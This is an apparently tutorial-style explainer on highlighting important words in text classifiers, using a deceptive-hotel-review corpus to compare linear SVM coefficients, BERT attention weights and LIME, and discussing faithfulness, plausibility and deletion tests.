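# Explaining Text Classifiers with Highlighted Words: Linear Coefficients, BERT Attention and LIME

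## Text classifiers and highlighted words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, praise and complaint, or genuine and fake reviews. It learns to do this from labelled examples. People who build or use one often want to know why it chose a class for a given text, and a common way to explain this is to highlight the words that weighed most in the decision.

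One hotel review begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay". Its writer praises a gorgeous, tidy room, thanks the hotel and promises to return. A classifier trained to detect fake reviews correctly labels the review deceptive. Seven of its words are highlighted in red for "deceptive" (ask, back, be, chicago, i, my, will) and three in green for "genuine" (on, that, very). Darker shades mark stronger associations. "Wonderful", "gorgeous" and "deluxe" are not highlighted, though a suspicious reader might well have picked them.

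Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used this review to teach people how to spot fake reviews. Each coloured word is a highlight. The red and green ones are signed highlights, because the colour shows which class a word supports. They also prepared an unsigned version in shades of blue, which shows that "chicago" and "on" matter but not that they support opposite classes.

### The reviews and the two classifiers

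The Chicago review belongs to a collection of 1,600 reviews, half genuine and half deceptive, of 20 hotels in the city. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected the positive reviews for *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. For the fake ones, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, one dollar a review. They asked each worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake customer review that sounded realistic and flattered the hotel. Each worker could submit only one review. The 400 fakes average 116 words, and the workers spent about eight minutes on each.

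To collect genuine reviews, Ott and colleagues started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept only five-star reviews, then removed those that were very short, not in English, or written by first-time reviewers, whom they considered more likely to post fakes. They drew 400 of the remaining 2,124 reviews, matching their lengths to those of the fake reviews.

*Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, by Ott, Cardie and Hancock, added the negative half of the corpus in a similar way, with 400 invented complaints of the kind a business might plant to slander a competitor and 400 genuine ones. The genuine complaints come from six sites, including Expedia, Yelp and TripAdvisor, according to the catalogue entry *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022).

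The deceptive labels are more certain than the genuine ones. The deceptive reviews are known to be invented because people were paid to write them, while the other reviews are presumed genuine because the sampling makes fakes unlikely. "Deceptive" here means only that someone who did not stay at the hotel wrote the review for a small fee. A classifier can do well on this data by learning how such workers write, but a hotelier with a grudge or a larger budget may write differently. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they call the task a constrained case of deception.

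People are bad at detecting fake reviews. Ott and colleagues gave 160 of the positive reviews to three student volunteers, who classified 62%, 57% and 53% of them correctly, when random guessing would give 50%. All three tended to judge reviews genuine, and one marked fewer than 12% as deceptive. Fakes are slightly easier to detect among negative reviews. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports human performance of 61% for the negative reviews and 57% for the positive.

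Lai and colleagues trained two classifiers on a random 80% of the 1,600 reviews and tested them on the other 320. The simpler one is a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It treats a review as a bag of words, meaning that it registers which words occur and ignores their order. For every word in its vocabulary it has learned one weight, the word's coefficient. To classify a review it adds up the coefficients of the words present, each multiplied by a value for that word's presence in the text, then adds a constant and looks at the sign of the total:

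class = sign(w · x + b)

Here x is the review's list of word values, w is the list of coefficients and b is the constant. Any model that classifies by such a sum is a linear classifier. This one labeled 276 of the 320 test reviews correctly (86.3%).

The other classifier is BERT, a neural network that learned general patterns of language from large text collections before Lai and colleagues trained it further on the hotel reviews. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a transformer, which represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates that list at every layer using the lists of all the tokens. Attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, set how much one token's new representation draws on each of the others. BERT also adds a token called [CLS] to the front of every text, and the final representation of [CLS] is the only input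 to its classification layer. BERT classified 291 of the 320 test reviews correctly (90.9%).

The gap between the two is 15 reviews on a single random split, so its exact size means little. A random split also puts reviews of the same hotel in both the training and test sets, which might let a classifier benefit from hotel-specific wording. Ott and colleagues avoided this by testing only on hotels absent from training, and their linear SVM on single words still reached 88.4% accuracy on the positive reviews. Both kinds of classifier are far better at this task than the people who might use them.

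### From scores to highlights

Each highlight is based on an importance score, a number that a method assigns to a word for one prediction. The method scores every word in the text, ranks the words by score, ignoring any minus sign, and colours the top k. Lai and colleagues set k to 10, which is about a fifth of the 47-word Chicago review but a much smaller share of a long one. The eleventh word is not highlighted, even if it scores almost as high as the tenth.

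Methods differ in where they get the scores. A built-in method takes them from the model itself, such as the coefficients of the linear SVM or BERT's attention weights from [CLS] to the other tokens. A post-hoc method analyzes the trained model from outside. LIME, for example, deletes words at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model, called the surrogate model, to the results. The coefficients of the SVM and of LIME's surrogate can be positive or negative, so they produce signed highlights, while attention weights are never negative and produce unsigned highlights.

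Attention and LIME can therefore highlight different words for the same BERT prediction. At most one of these sets can be the best description of what BERT did, and looking at the words won't tell us which is better.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. It distinguishes two easily confused properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model used. Comparing highlights with the words people would have marked measures plausibility, not whether the model relied on those words.

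In one of the datasets used by DeYoung and colleagues, the highlighted words would have seemed sensible to a reader but showed almost nothing about what drove the output. A neural network sorted articles on clinical trials by whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change some outcome. Its attention weights matched much of the evidence that human annotators had marked, with an agreement score of 0.506 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for random scores. Yet when DeYoung and colleagues deleted the words with the most attention, the network's probability for its own answer rose by only 0.002 on average, about as much as when they deleted words at random.

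That network was a poor classifier, though, and deleting the words chosen by other methods did not change its output much either. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a clearer example from images. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on digits with randomly assigned labels, so it could do no better than guess. Many popular methods still produced maps of "important" pixels that traced the digit neatly, almost as they did for a properly trained model.

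The word "chicago" is the opposite case, because highlighting it is faithful but not plausible. It is faithful because the linear SVM adds the word's coefficient to the sum that decides the class. Before their large experiments, Lai and colleagues met with 16 graduate students, 12 of whom had studied example reviews with highlights. All 12 were confused about why the coloured words should point to either class, and one could find no "rhyme or reason" in them. The highlight doesn't convey the probable reason, which is that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there mention particular places. Ott and colleagues had found the same word at the top of their own classifier's list for deceptive reviews nine years earlier.

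### The deletion test

Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the words a neural network actually used. Researchers usually substitute a deletion test, which removes words from the text according to the highlights and checks whether the output responds as expected. DeYoung and colleagues define two forms of this test. Here, p is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the whole text.

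comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

A high comprehensiveness is good, since taking out the words that mattered ought to hurt. For sufficiency a low value is good, because the words that mattered ought to carry the prediction by themselves. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give a small example with the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A classifier rates it positive with probability 0.7. Without the highlighted words the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose now that the highlighted words alone give 0.6. Sufficiency is then 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. (Hsia and colleagues themselves subtract the other way round, so that higher is better on both measures.)

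Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different failures. If a review contains two strong cues and a method highlights only one, that cue may be enough to preserve the prediction, so the method scores well on sufficiency. Deleting the highlighted cue changes little because the other remains, and the resulting low comprehensiveness reveals the omission.

Both depend on the number of words deleted. DeYoung and colleagues either delete the average number of words that people marked in that dataset, or repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also run the test on random scores, and a method that does no better than these has not identified which words matter to the classifier.

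The test has a weakness that no choice of k removes. A review without its ten most telling words is unlike anything people write or the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's probability may drop because evidence is missing or because the input is unusual. To show how far this can inflate scores, Hsia and colleagues wrapped a BERT classifier in a second network that detects whether a text is whole, has lost its highlighted words, or consists only of them. The wrapper sends whole texts to the original classifier and outputs whatever probability gives the best score for the other two kinds. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the highlights or the predictions on whole reviews. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 in the wrapped model, compared with 0.38 for LIME in the original model.

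The trick requires a model deliberately built to distort the score, and there is no reason to think an ordinary BERT does this. Still, because the trick is possible, a score can't be treated as an absolute measure of faithfulness. It is safer to compare several methods on the same unaltered classifier, with random words as a baseline, though texts with words removed are unnatural and may still favour one method over another.

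### Who reads highlights

A developer reads highlights to find faults before they cause harm. A classifier that relies on a hotel's name or a stray punctuation mark, for example, may be far less accurate on new data. The developer has the model, the test data and the error rate, and can use them to investigate a suspicious word. Plausible but unfaithful highlights do the most damage in this setting because they make a faulty model look sound.

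Other readers use highlights to help them make a decision. Someone choosing a hotel has to judge whether a review is honest, and may see only the coloured words, without the model's predicted class or accuracy. Highlights can change how often such a reader is right. People also use them to defend decisions. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explanations as a means of justifying their decisions, but she considers current methods generally unreliable for this purpose. Although people are poor at detecting fake reviews, Lai and colleagues would still rather improve human judgement than leave the decision to a model, because they think a government should not have the authority to block information automatically.

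How a reader can use an odd highlight depends on how the model relates to human knowledge. Lai and colleagues distinguish models that imitate people from models that discover patterns people do not know. When a model imitates people, as in object recognition, people supply the labels and count as the standard. A model used for discovery can be right where most people are wrong, because its labels come from events in the world, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail or whether a reviewer ever stayed at the hotel. These uses are the ends of a scale, and a model that imitates experts can still teach a novice something new.

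When a model imitates people, an implausible highlight is good evidence of a fault. If an image classifier recognises a dog by the grass around it, anyone can see the mistake. When a model discovers patterns, an implausible highlight may be a fault or a finding, and the reader lacks the knowledge to tell which. The highlight on "Chicago" can be useful or misleading. The word is a real cue in these 1,600 reviews, and a reader who dismisses it as nonsense loses useful information. But in a review of a New York hotel, as Lai and colleagues point out, a mention of Chicago might be a specific comparison by someone who has stayed in both cities, and the red highlight would then mislead. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know why the word matters, which the students in the small study kept asking.

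## Highlights from the coefficients of a linear classifier

Anyone with the coefficients of the linear SVM that Lai and colleagues trained can calculate its sum by hand, and the highlights come from that same sum.

### From counts to a score

Written out word by word, the sum is

score = b + Σ w_j x_j

Here x_j is the number of times word j occurs in the text, w_j is its coefficient, and b is the intercept. An absent word has x_j = 0, so it adds nothing to the score. Below, a positive score means the text is classified as genuine, and a negative score means it is classified as deceptive.

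Take an invented review in which only four words have coefficients other than zero, and an invented classifier with an intercept of −0.2:

| Word | Coefficient | Count | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| chicago | −1.1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| my | −0.6 | 2 | −1.2 |
| on | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| very | +0.2 | 1 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to −1.6. Adding the intercept gives a score of −1.8, so the classifier labels the review deceptive. All four words are in the top ten, so a program would colour "chicago" and "my" as deceptive and "on" and "very" as genuine.

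### Coefficient or contribution

The ranking depends on which column of the table the program uses. "Chicago" has the largest coefficient, while "my" makes the largest contribution because it occurs twice.

The hotel-review studies rank words by the size of the coefficient, |w_j|. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, highlighted the ten words with the largest coefficients in each review, and the later experiments kept this rule. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, point out that this ranking still explains a single prediction, since the ten words are chosen only from that review. The alternative is to rank by |w_j x_j|. ELI5, a Python library for inspecting classifiers, does something close to this. It colours each word by its contribution to the prediction, according to its *scikit-learn* page.

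Each ranking corresponds to a different deletion. Removing one occurrence of a word changes the score by w_j, and removing every occurrence changes it by w_j x_j. The invented review scores −0.7 with "chicago" removed and −0.6 with both occurrences of "my" removed, a slightly bigger change. With all three removed, it scores +0.5 and the label flips to genuine. The deletion test is easy to trust for a linear classifier on plain counts because the remaining words contribute exactly what they did before. The shortened text may look strange to a person, but that strangeness cannot affect the score.

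Contribution is therefore the better guide to what produced a single prediction. But ranking by coefficient gives a word the same importance score in every review, which may make the pattern easier to learn from examples. The two rankings agree whenever x_j records only presence or absence, and they differ little in short texts, where most words occur once. The words that repeat are mostly ones like "I", "my" and "the".

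### Rescaled counts

Many text classifiers don't use plain counts. TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, makes common words count less. In its basic form

x_j = count of word j × log(N / n_j)

where N is the number of training texts and n_j is how many of them contain the word. Suppose "my" occurs in half of the training reviews and "chicago" in a quarter. With natural logarithms their factors are 0.69 and 1.39, so two occurrences of "my" now have the same value as one "chicago". If the coefficients stayed as they were, "my" would contribute −0.83 and "chicago" −1.53, and "chicago" would lead both rankings.

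The coefficients would change, because the classifier has to be retrained on the new values. It could undo the rescaling by learning a larger coefficient for "my", but it usually does so only partly, because training penalises large coefficients. A weakness of ranking words by coefficient is that a coefficient's size depends on the scale of the word's values. Under TF-IDF, a common word can have a large coefficient and still add little to the score.

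ELI5's tutorial *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline* trains a linear classifier to sort newsgroup posts into four topics (atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine) and uses a post about kidney stones as an example. With plain word counts as features, "do" and "my" received high weights for medicine. The tutorial suggests that such words may act as a second intercept because they occur in so many posts. Removing common words with a ready-made list raised test accuracy from 85.2% to 87.1%, and using TF-IDF without the list raised it to 89.2%.

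The same clean-up could be harmful for hotel reviews. Most of the ten highlighted words in the Chicago review are common ones such as "my", "be" and "on", and at least some of them are real cues. The guidelines that Lai and colleagues gave their participants list "on", along with "bathroom" and "location", as a sign of the spatial detail typical of genuine reviews.

Length normalisation divides all of a text's values by one number, such as its word count, so that long texts don't get extreme scores merely for being long. For given coefficients, this doesn't change how the words within a text rank by contribution. However, deleting a word no longer changes the score by exactly that word's contribution. If the five word occurrences in the table are the entire review, the score becomes −0.2 − 1.6/5 = −0.52, of which the two occurrences of "my" contribute −0.24. Subtracting that contribution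 would leave −0.28, but deleting both occurrences shortens the review to three words, which raises the weight of each remaining word and gives a score of −0.33.

### Credit for absent words

So far each word's contribution has been measured from zero, as though the natural comparison were an empty review. Another way to divide the score starts from an average review and gives each word

w_j (x_j − average x_j)

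SHAP is a family of methods that use a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the words. For a linear model, SHAP reduces to this formula if it treats the words as independent. Lai, Cai and Tan used SHAP's version for linear models on their SVM.

Suppose the average review contains "chicago" 0.5 times, "my" 1.5 times, "on" once and "very" 0.4 times. Suppose also that "location" has a coefficient of +0.7 and an average count of 0.3, and that it doesn't occur in the invented review. The average review scores −0.86, and the differences account for the remaining −0.94:

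| Word | Count minus average | Contribution from average |
|---|---|---|
| chicago | +0.5 | −0.55 |
| my | +0.5 | −0.30 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| very | +0.6 | +0.12 |
| location | −0.3 | −0.21 |

"Chicago" now has the largest contribution as well. "On" contributes nothing because the review uses it exactly as often as the average review does. "Location" counts towards deceptive because it is missing, which makes the score lower than it would be if the review used the word as often as average. Highlights cannot show this part of the explanation under any ranking, because the word is not on the page to colour.

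### Words that share weight

These sums describe the model exactly but are less reliable as descriptions of hotel reviews, partly because words occur together.

Suppose "michigan" and "avenue" always appear as a pair, and together they should add 0.8 to the classifier's score. Their coefficients could be 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.8 and −1.0. All three choices give the same predictions for every review that contains both words. The last would colour one word green and the other red, although they form a single street name.

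Regularisation, the penalty on large coefficients, helps to settle the choice. Training minimises the errors on the training texts plus this penalty, which comes in two common forms:

L2 penalty = λ Σ w_j²

L1 penalty = λ Σ |w_j|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Leaving λ aside, the L2 penalty is 0.64 for the coefficients 0.8 and 0 but only 0.32 for 0.4 and 0.4, so L2 splits the weight evenly between the two words. The L1 penalty is 0.8 for both pairs, so it doesn't favor either split. When one word is slightly more useful than the other, which is normal in real text, L1 tends to give it most of the weight and push the other word's coefficient towards zero.

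Highlights can mislead a reader under either L1 or L2 regularisation. L2 can spread weight over several correlated words, so that none reaches the top ten even if their total weight is large. L1 may give weight to only one of two correlated words, so the other is not highlighted and seems unrelated to the class.

Lai, Cai and Tan trained SVMs with an L1 and an L2 penalty. On the hotel reviews, the L2 SVM was more accurate, at 86.3% against 84.4%. On restaurant reviews from Yelp, the ten most important words of the two SVMs overlapped more than those of any other two models they compared, which included BERT. So the penalty affects the highlights less than the kind of model does, though this overlap is an average and is little evidence about a particular pair of words.

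### Words that cancel noise

A word can also receive a large coefficient without being related to the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this with an example from brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor picks up the brain signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so their weights are 1 and −1, which are equal in size even though the second sensor does not record the brain signal.

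The same can happen with two words. Imagine a hotel named Hilton Chicago. Half of the genuine writers and half of the fake ones give its full name once, and every fake writer also mentions the city one extra time. There are then four types of review, and the rule score = 0.5 − chicago + hilton sorts them perfectly:

| Review | "chicago" | "hilton" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, hotel not named | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
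| Genuine, hotel named | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Fake, hotel not named | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fake, hotel named | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

"Hilton" is equally common in both classes, so the word alone can't distinguish them. "Chicago" alone can't separate a genuine review that names the hotel from a fake one that mentions only the city. Subtracting the count of "Hilton" from the count of "Chicago" removes the mentions of "Chicago" that belong to the hotel's name and leaves only the extra ones. But the highlights would colour "hilton" green as strongly as they colour "chicago" red, and a reader would wrongly conclude that people who write "Hilton" tend to be honest.

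Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may have to adjust the reading for age, which gives age a weight. A suppressor can get a larger weight than the informative feature. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other has practically none (0.04). The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92 and gives the uninformative feature twice the weight of the informative one.

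Regularisation reduces this problem but does not remove it. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors each, mixing a weak signal with a much stronger distractor, and compared the classifiers' weights with the true map of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. All three classifiers put large weights on an area that contained only the distractor.

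Their remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the Hilton example, the covariance is −0.25 for "chicago" and exactly 0 for "hilton". *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for a general two-feature model. Another approach is to remove the correlations between features before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compared several ways of doing this and found that only partial regression eliminated the suppressor's influence in the two-feature case.

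Unlike the coefficient, the covariance does not describe what the classifier does. Deleting "Hilton" from the genuine review that names the hotel lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.5 and flips the label, yet the covariance for "hilton" is zero. The covariance also assigns importance to any word that tends to accompany a real cue, even if the classifier gives that word no coefficient. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that suppressors refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That is fair if interpreting the model means learning what fake reviews are like. For a developer who wants to know why the classifier chose a label, the coefficient is the right measure, and "hilton" should be highlighted.

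It is less clear how often suppressors reach the top ten in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that Haufe and colleagues' examples are special cases with weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one resting patient and added an artificial signal to some of them, varying its strength and the number of electrodes that carried it. Electrodes without the signal rarely ranked among a linear SVM's top ten, except when the signal was weak. They concede that it is hard to know which of these situations a real problem resembles. They also did not vary how the electrodes' noise was correlated.

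Neither simulation used text, where a classifier may have thousands of correlated words. Someone with the training data can at least check a suspicious word by comparing its average count in the two classes. A word with a large coefficient but nearly equal averages, like "hilton", is probably cancelling something in the other words' counts. "Chicago" is more likely to be a real cue, since there is a plausible reason why fake reviewers would use it more.

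### Negation and word order

A bag of words cannot represent which word "not" applies to. "The room was clean, not noisy" and "The room was noisy, not clean" contain the same words the same number of times, so they get the same score and each word gets the same colour in both. The highlights are faithful, because the classifier does treat the two sentences alike, but a reader who sees "clean" coloured in "not clean" may assume that the classifier took the negation into account.

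Adding pairs of neighbouring words to the vocabulary solves part of the problem, since "not clean" can then have its own coefficient. But it also multiplies the number of coefficients, and because each pair is correlated with the two words it contains, the weight can be divided among them in even more ways.

### More than two classes

With two classes, one list of coefficients is enough, because evidence against "deceptive" is evidence for "genuine". With more classes, a linear classifier usually has a separate list of coefficients and intercept for each class, and it chooses the class with the highest score. A positive contribution to a class's score is then evidence for that class, and a negative one is evidence against it but doesn't show which other class is more likely.

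In the first version of its newsgroup classifier, which used the full messages including the email headers, ELI5 obtained these sums for the post about kidney stones:

| Class | Sum over the words | Intercept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +8.958 | −5.013 | +3.945 |
| Computer graphics | −3.213 | −1.379 | −4.592 |
| Christianity | −6.899 | −0.258 | −7.157 |
| Atheism | +1.743 | −10.453 | −8.709 |

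(The last row differs by 0.001 because of rounding.) Medicine has by far the highest score. The row for atheism shows how much highlights can leave out when the intercept is large. Together, the words of the post raise the score for atheism, but it is still the lowest of the four because its intercept is so far below zero. ELI5 lists the intercept in a separate table because it doesn't correspond to any word in the text.

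A program has to choose a class before it can colour the words, and the same word may change colour depending on the class. For example, "graphics" has a coefficient of +1.702 for computer graphics and −2.171 for medicine. To explain why the classifier preferred medicine to computer graphics, the program subtracts the computer graphics coefficients from the medicine coefficients, which gives −3.873 for "graphics". A word that supports both classes equally gets zero in this comparison, even if it would be among the strongest highlights for either class alone.

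The coefficients also revealed a fault in the training data. The word with the largest coefficient for medicine was "pitt", ahead of "doctor", and for atheism it was "mathew", ahead of "atheism" itself. The classifier had learned parts of names and email addresses from the message headers. After ELI5 removed the headers and footers and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.2%. The tutorial still treats the change as an improvement, because the classifier had gained accuracy on the old test by recognising senders from the training data.

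## Highlights from BERT's attention weights

Unlike a linear classifier, BERT has no fixed coefficient for a word such as "chicago". It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes with the rest of the text, so the same word can matter much more in one review than in another. BERT's attention weights are the numbers inside it that look most like importance scores. BERT already computes them when it makes a prediction, so highlights based on them require almost no extra computation.

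### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave its attention this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get its query, key and value vectors. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token. To find how much token i should draw on token j, the network takes the dot product of i's query and j's key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A larger dot product means a better match. QKᵀ contains the dot products for all pairs of tokens, and d is the number of entries in a query or key.

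Softmax then turns each row of matches into weights. It raises e to the power of each number in the row and divides each result by the sum of the results. Exponentials are always positive, so the weights are too, and dividing by the sum makes each row add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the first token's scaled matches with them are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the first token is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third.

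Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, so BERT, where d is 64, divides them by 8. Without this division, the matches in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first token would get more than 99.9% of the weight.

Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so a weight means little unless the reader knows the length of the text. The average weight is 0.1 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.0033 in one of 300. A program that colours words therefore has to set its shades separately for each text.

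One such calculation is called a head. The BERT model in the hotel-review studies has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each of the 144 heads has its own matrices and produces its own table of weights. For a text of 300 tokens, each head produces 90,000 weights, and all 144 heads produce almost 13 million. Each layer combines the outputs of its heads, adds the result to the tokens' old vectors (a residual connection) and passes each token's vector through a small feed-forward network.

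### From 13 million weights to ten words

Lai, Cai and Tan use only the [CLS] row of each head in the final layer, and Lai and colleagues do the same. This row contains the attention weights for the last step at which information from other tokens can reach the vector passed to the classification layer. With 12 heads, a 300-token text has 3,600 of these weights, and averaging over the heads leaves one weight per token.

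The next step is to turn tokens into words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave the model a vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, so it has to split rarer words. Lai, Cai and Tan match the pieces to ordinary words by their positions in the text:

weight of a word = Σ (share of the piece's characters inside the word) × (weight of the piece)

Usually each piece lies inside one word, and the formula adds up the weights of the word's pieces. When a piece spans two words, the formula divides its weight between them according to how many of its letters fall in each. For example, the Chicago review contains "didn't", which the studies' word splitter, spaCy, divides into "did" and "n't", while BERT divides it into "didn", an apostrophe and "t". Three of the four letters of "didn" belong to "did", so "did" receives three quarters of that piece's weight. "n't" receives the remaining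 quarter, plus the weights of the apostrophe and the "t".

Take the sentence "The concierge in Chicago was lovely." and suppose that BERT splits "concierge" into three pieces. Besides [CLS], BERT adds a separator token, [SEP], at the end. With invented weights, averaged over the heads, the calculation looks like this:

| Word or token | Weight of its pieces | Total | Share after dropping [CLS], [SEP] and the full stop |
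|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |
| the | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| concierge | 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| in | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| chicago | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| was | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| lovely | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| . | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |
| [SEP] | 0.45 | 0.45 | – |

"Concierge" ranks first among the words because the program adds the weights of its pieces, although no single piece has as much weight as "chicago" or "lovely". Averaging the pieces would give "concierge" 0.033 and put it third. Adding keeps the total weight at 1, but it gives higher scores to words that BERT splits, which are mostly rare.

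Dropping the special tokens and the full stop, then rescaling the remaining weights, preserves the words' ranking but triples their apparent importance. The six words received only a third of the attention, but after rescaling they seem to have received all of it. The highlights would look just as strong in a sentence whose words had received 90%.

[SEP] has no characters in the review, so it cannot be highlighted, but a full stop can be. Lai, Cai and Tan's list of BERT's ten most important "words" for a restaurant review that praises a chicken burrito includes a full stop.

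The recipe also covers only the text that fits within BERT's input limit. Lai, Cai and Tan set this limit at 300 tokens for hotel reviews, 128 for single sentences from film reviews and 512 for restaurant reviews. The hotel reviews average 164 tokens before BERT splits any words, so most of them fit. Text past the limit can't affect the prediction or get a colour, and a reader who doesn't know about the limit may think BERT processed that text and gave it little weight.

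### Separators and attention sinks

The large share for [SEP] in the example is realistic. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that [SEP] received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Most passages were 128 tokens long and had two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would have given those two about 1/64. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and those in the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

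That result came from BERT before any training on a classification task. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, trained it further on seven tasks, including the classification of film reviews, and looked at the attention weights that the recipe uses, those from [CLS] in the final layer. [SEP] got the most attention on most of the tasks, and punctuation did on the rest. They had expected words that mattered for the task, such as negations, to stand out across the network. Some heads did put more weight on such words after the training, but the amount was negligible compared with the weight on [CLS] and [SEP].

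Clark and colleagues suspect that attention to [SEP] is a way of doing nothing. A head's weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when nothing is relevant. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and it puts its weight on [SEP] for most words that aren't nouns. To test this, Clark and colleagues measured how much a small change in each attention weight would alter BERT's success at guessing hidden words. From layer 5 onwards, changes in the attention to [SEP] made very little difference.

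Researchers now call a token that collects attention in this way an attention sink. In language models that read from left to right, the sink is typically the first token of the text. BERT doesn't always have a sink at its special tokens. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022), one of the few checks on anything other than ordinary prose, found very low attention to both [CLS] and [SEP] when the input was program code.

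Leaving [SEP] out of the highlights is harmless if attention to it does nothing. But *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, warns against drawing conclusions from the attention between words alone, because the functions of the special tokens are not well understood. The measurements by Clark and colleagues don't settle whether attention to [SEP] matters in a hotel-review classifier, since they concern the guessing of hidden words and not the [CLS] row of a model trained to classify. Leaving out punctuation is harder to justify, because by the last layer the vector at a full stop may contain information from the whole sentence before it. A program that skips full stops would not show [CLS] drawing on that information.

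### Why the highlights have no sign

A small change to the classifier shows that a positive attention weight doesn't always mean support for the predicted class. The lack of negative weights isn't enough to establish this, since all the positive weights could still mean support for that class.

After BERT's last layer, a classification layer scores each class by multiplying the final [CLS] vector by that class's weights and adding a constant, the bias. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a review scores +1.1 for deceptive and −1.1 for genuine, its probability of being deceptive is 0.90. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias in the classification layer would swap the two scores, and the same review would have a 0.90 probability of being genuine. The highlights would stay the same, because BERT computes all 13 million attention weights before the classification layer.

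Attention highlights don't show which class a word supports. The word "chicago" has the same shade of blue whether it pushed the review towards the predicted class or away from it, so knowing which class BERT chose doesn't tell the reader which highlighted words supported it. In the linear SVM's highlights, the sign of a word's coefficient determines whether the word is red or green.

The same holds for any number of classes. If BERT sorted newsgroup posts into four topics, each post would have one set of highlights rather than a separate set for each topic. The highlights also would not show whether BERT was nearly certain that a post was about medicine or almost undecided.

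Attention weights have no sign, which makes them awkward to compare with other methods' scores. In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) applied the same [CLS] method to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers, for an experiment with readers. To allow a comparison, they set all negative LIME and SHAP scores to zero. All three methods' highlights then appeared in shades of blue, but words highlighted by LIME and SHAP supported the predicted class, while words highlighted by attention could have supported or opposed it.

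### Which heads and which layer

The recipe counts the 12 heads equally, but each layer of BERT multiplies their joined outputs by another learned matrix, which can make one head count for much more than another. Kovaleva and colleagues found that switching off certain heads improved BERT's results by up to 3.2 percentage points. An average includes the attention weights of such heads along with those of useful ones.

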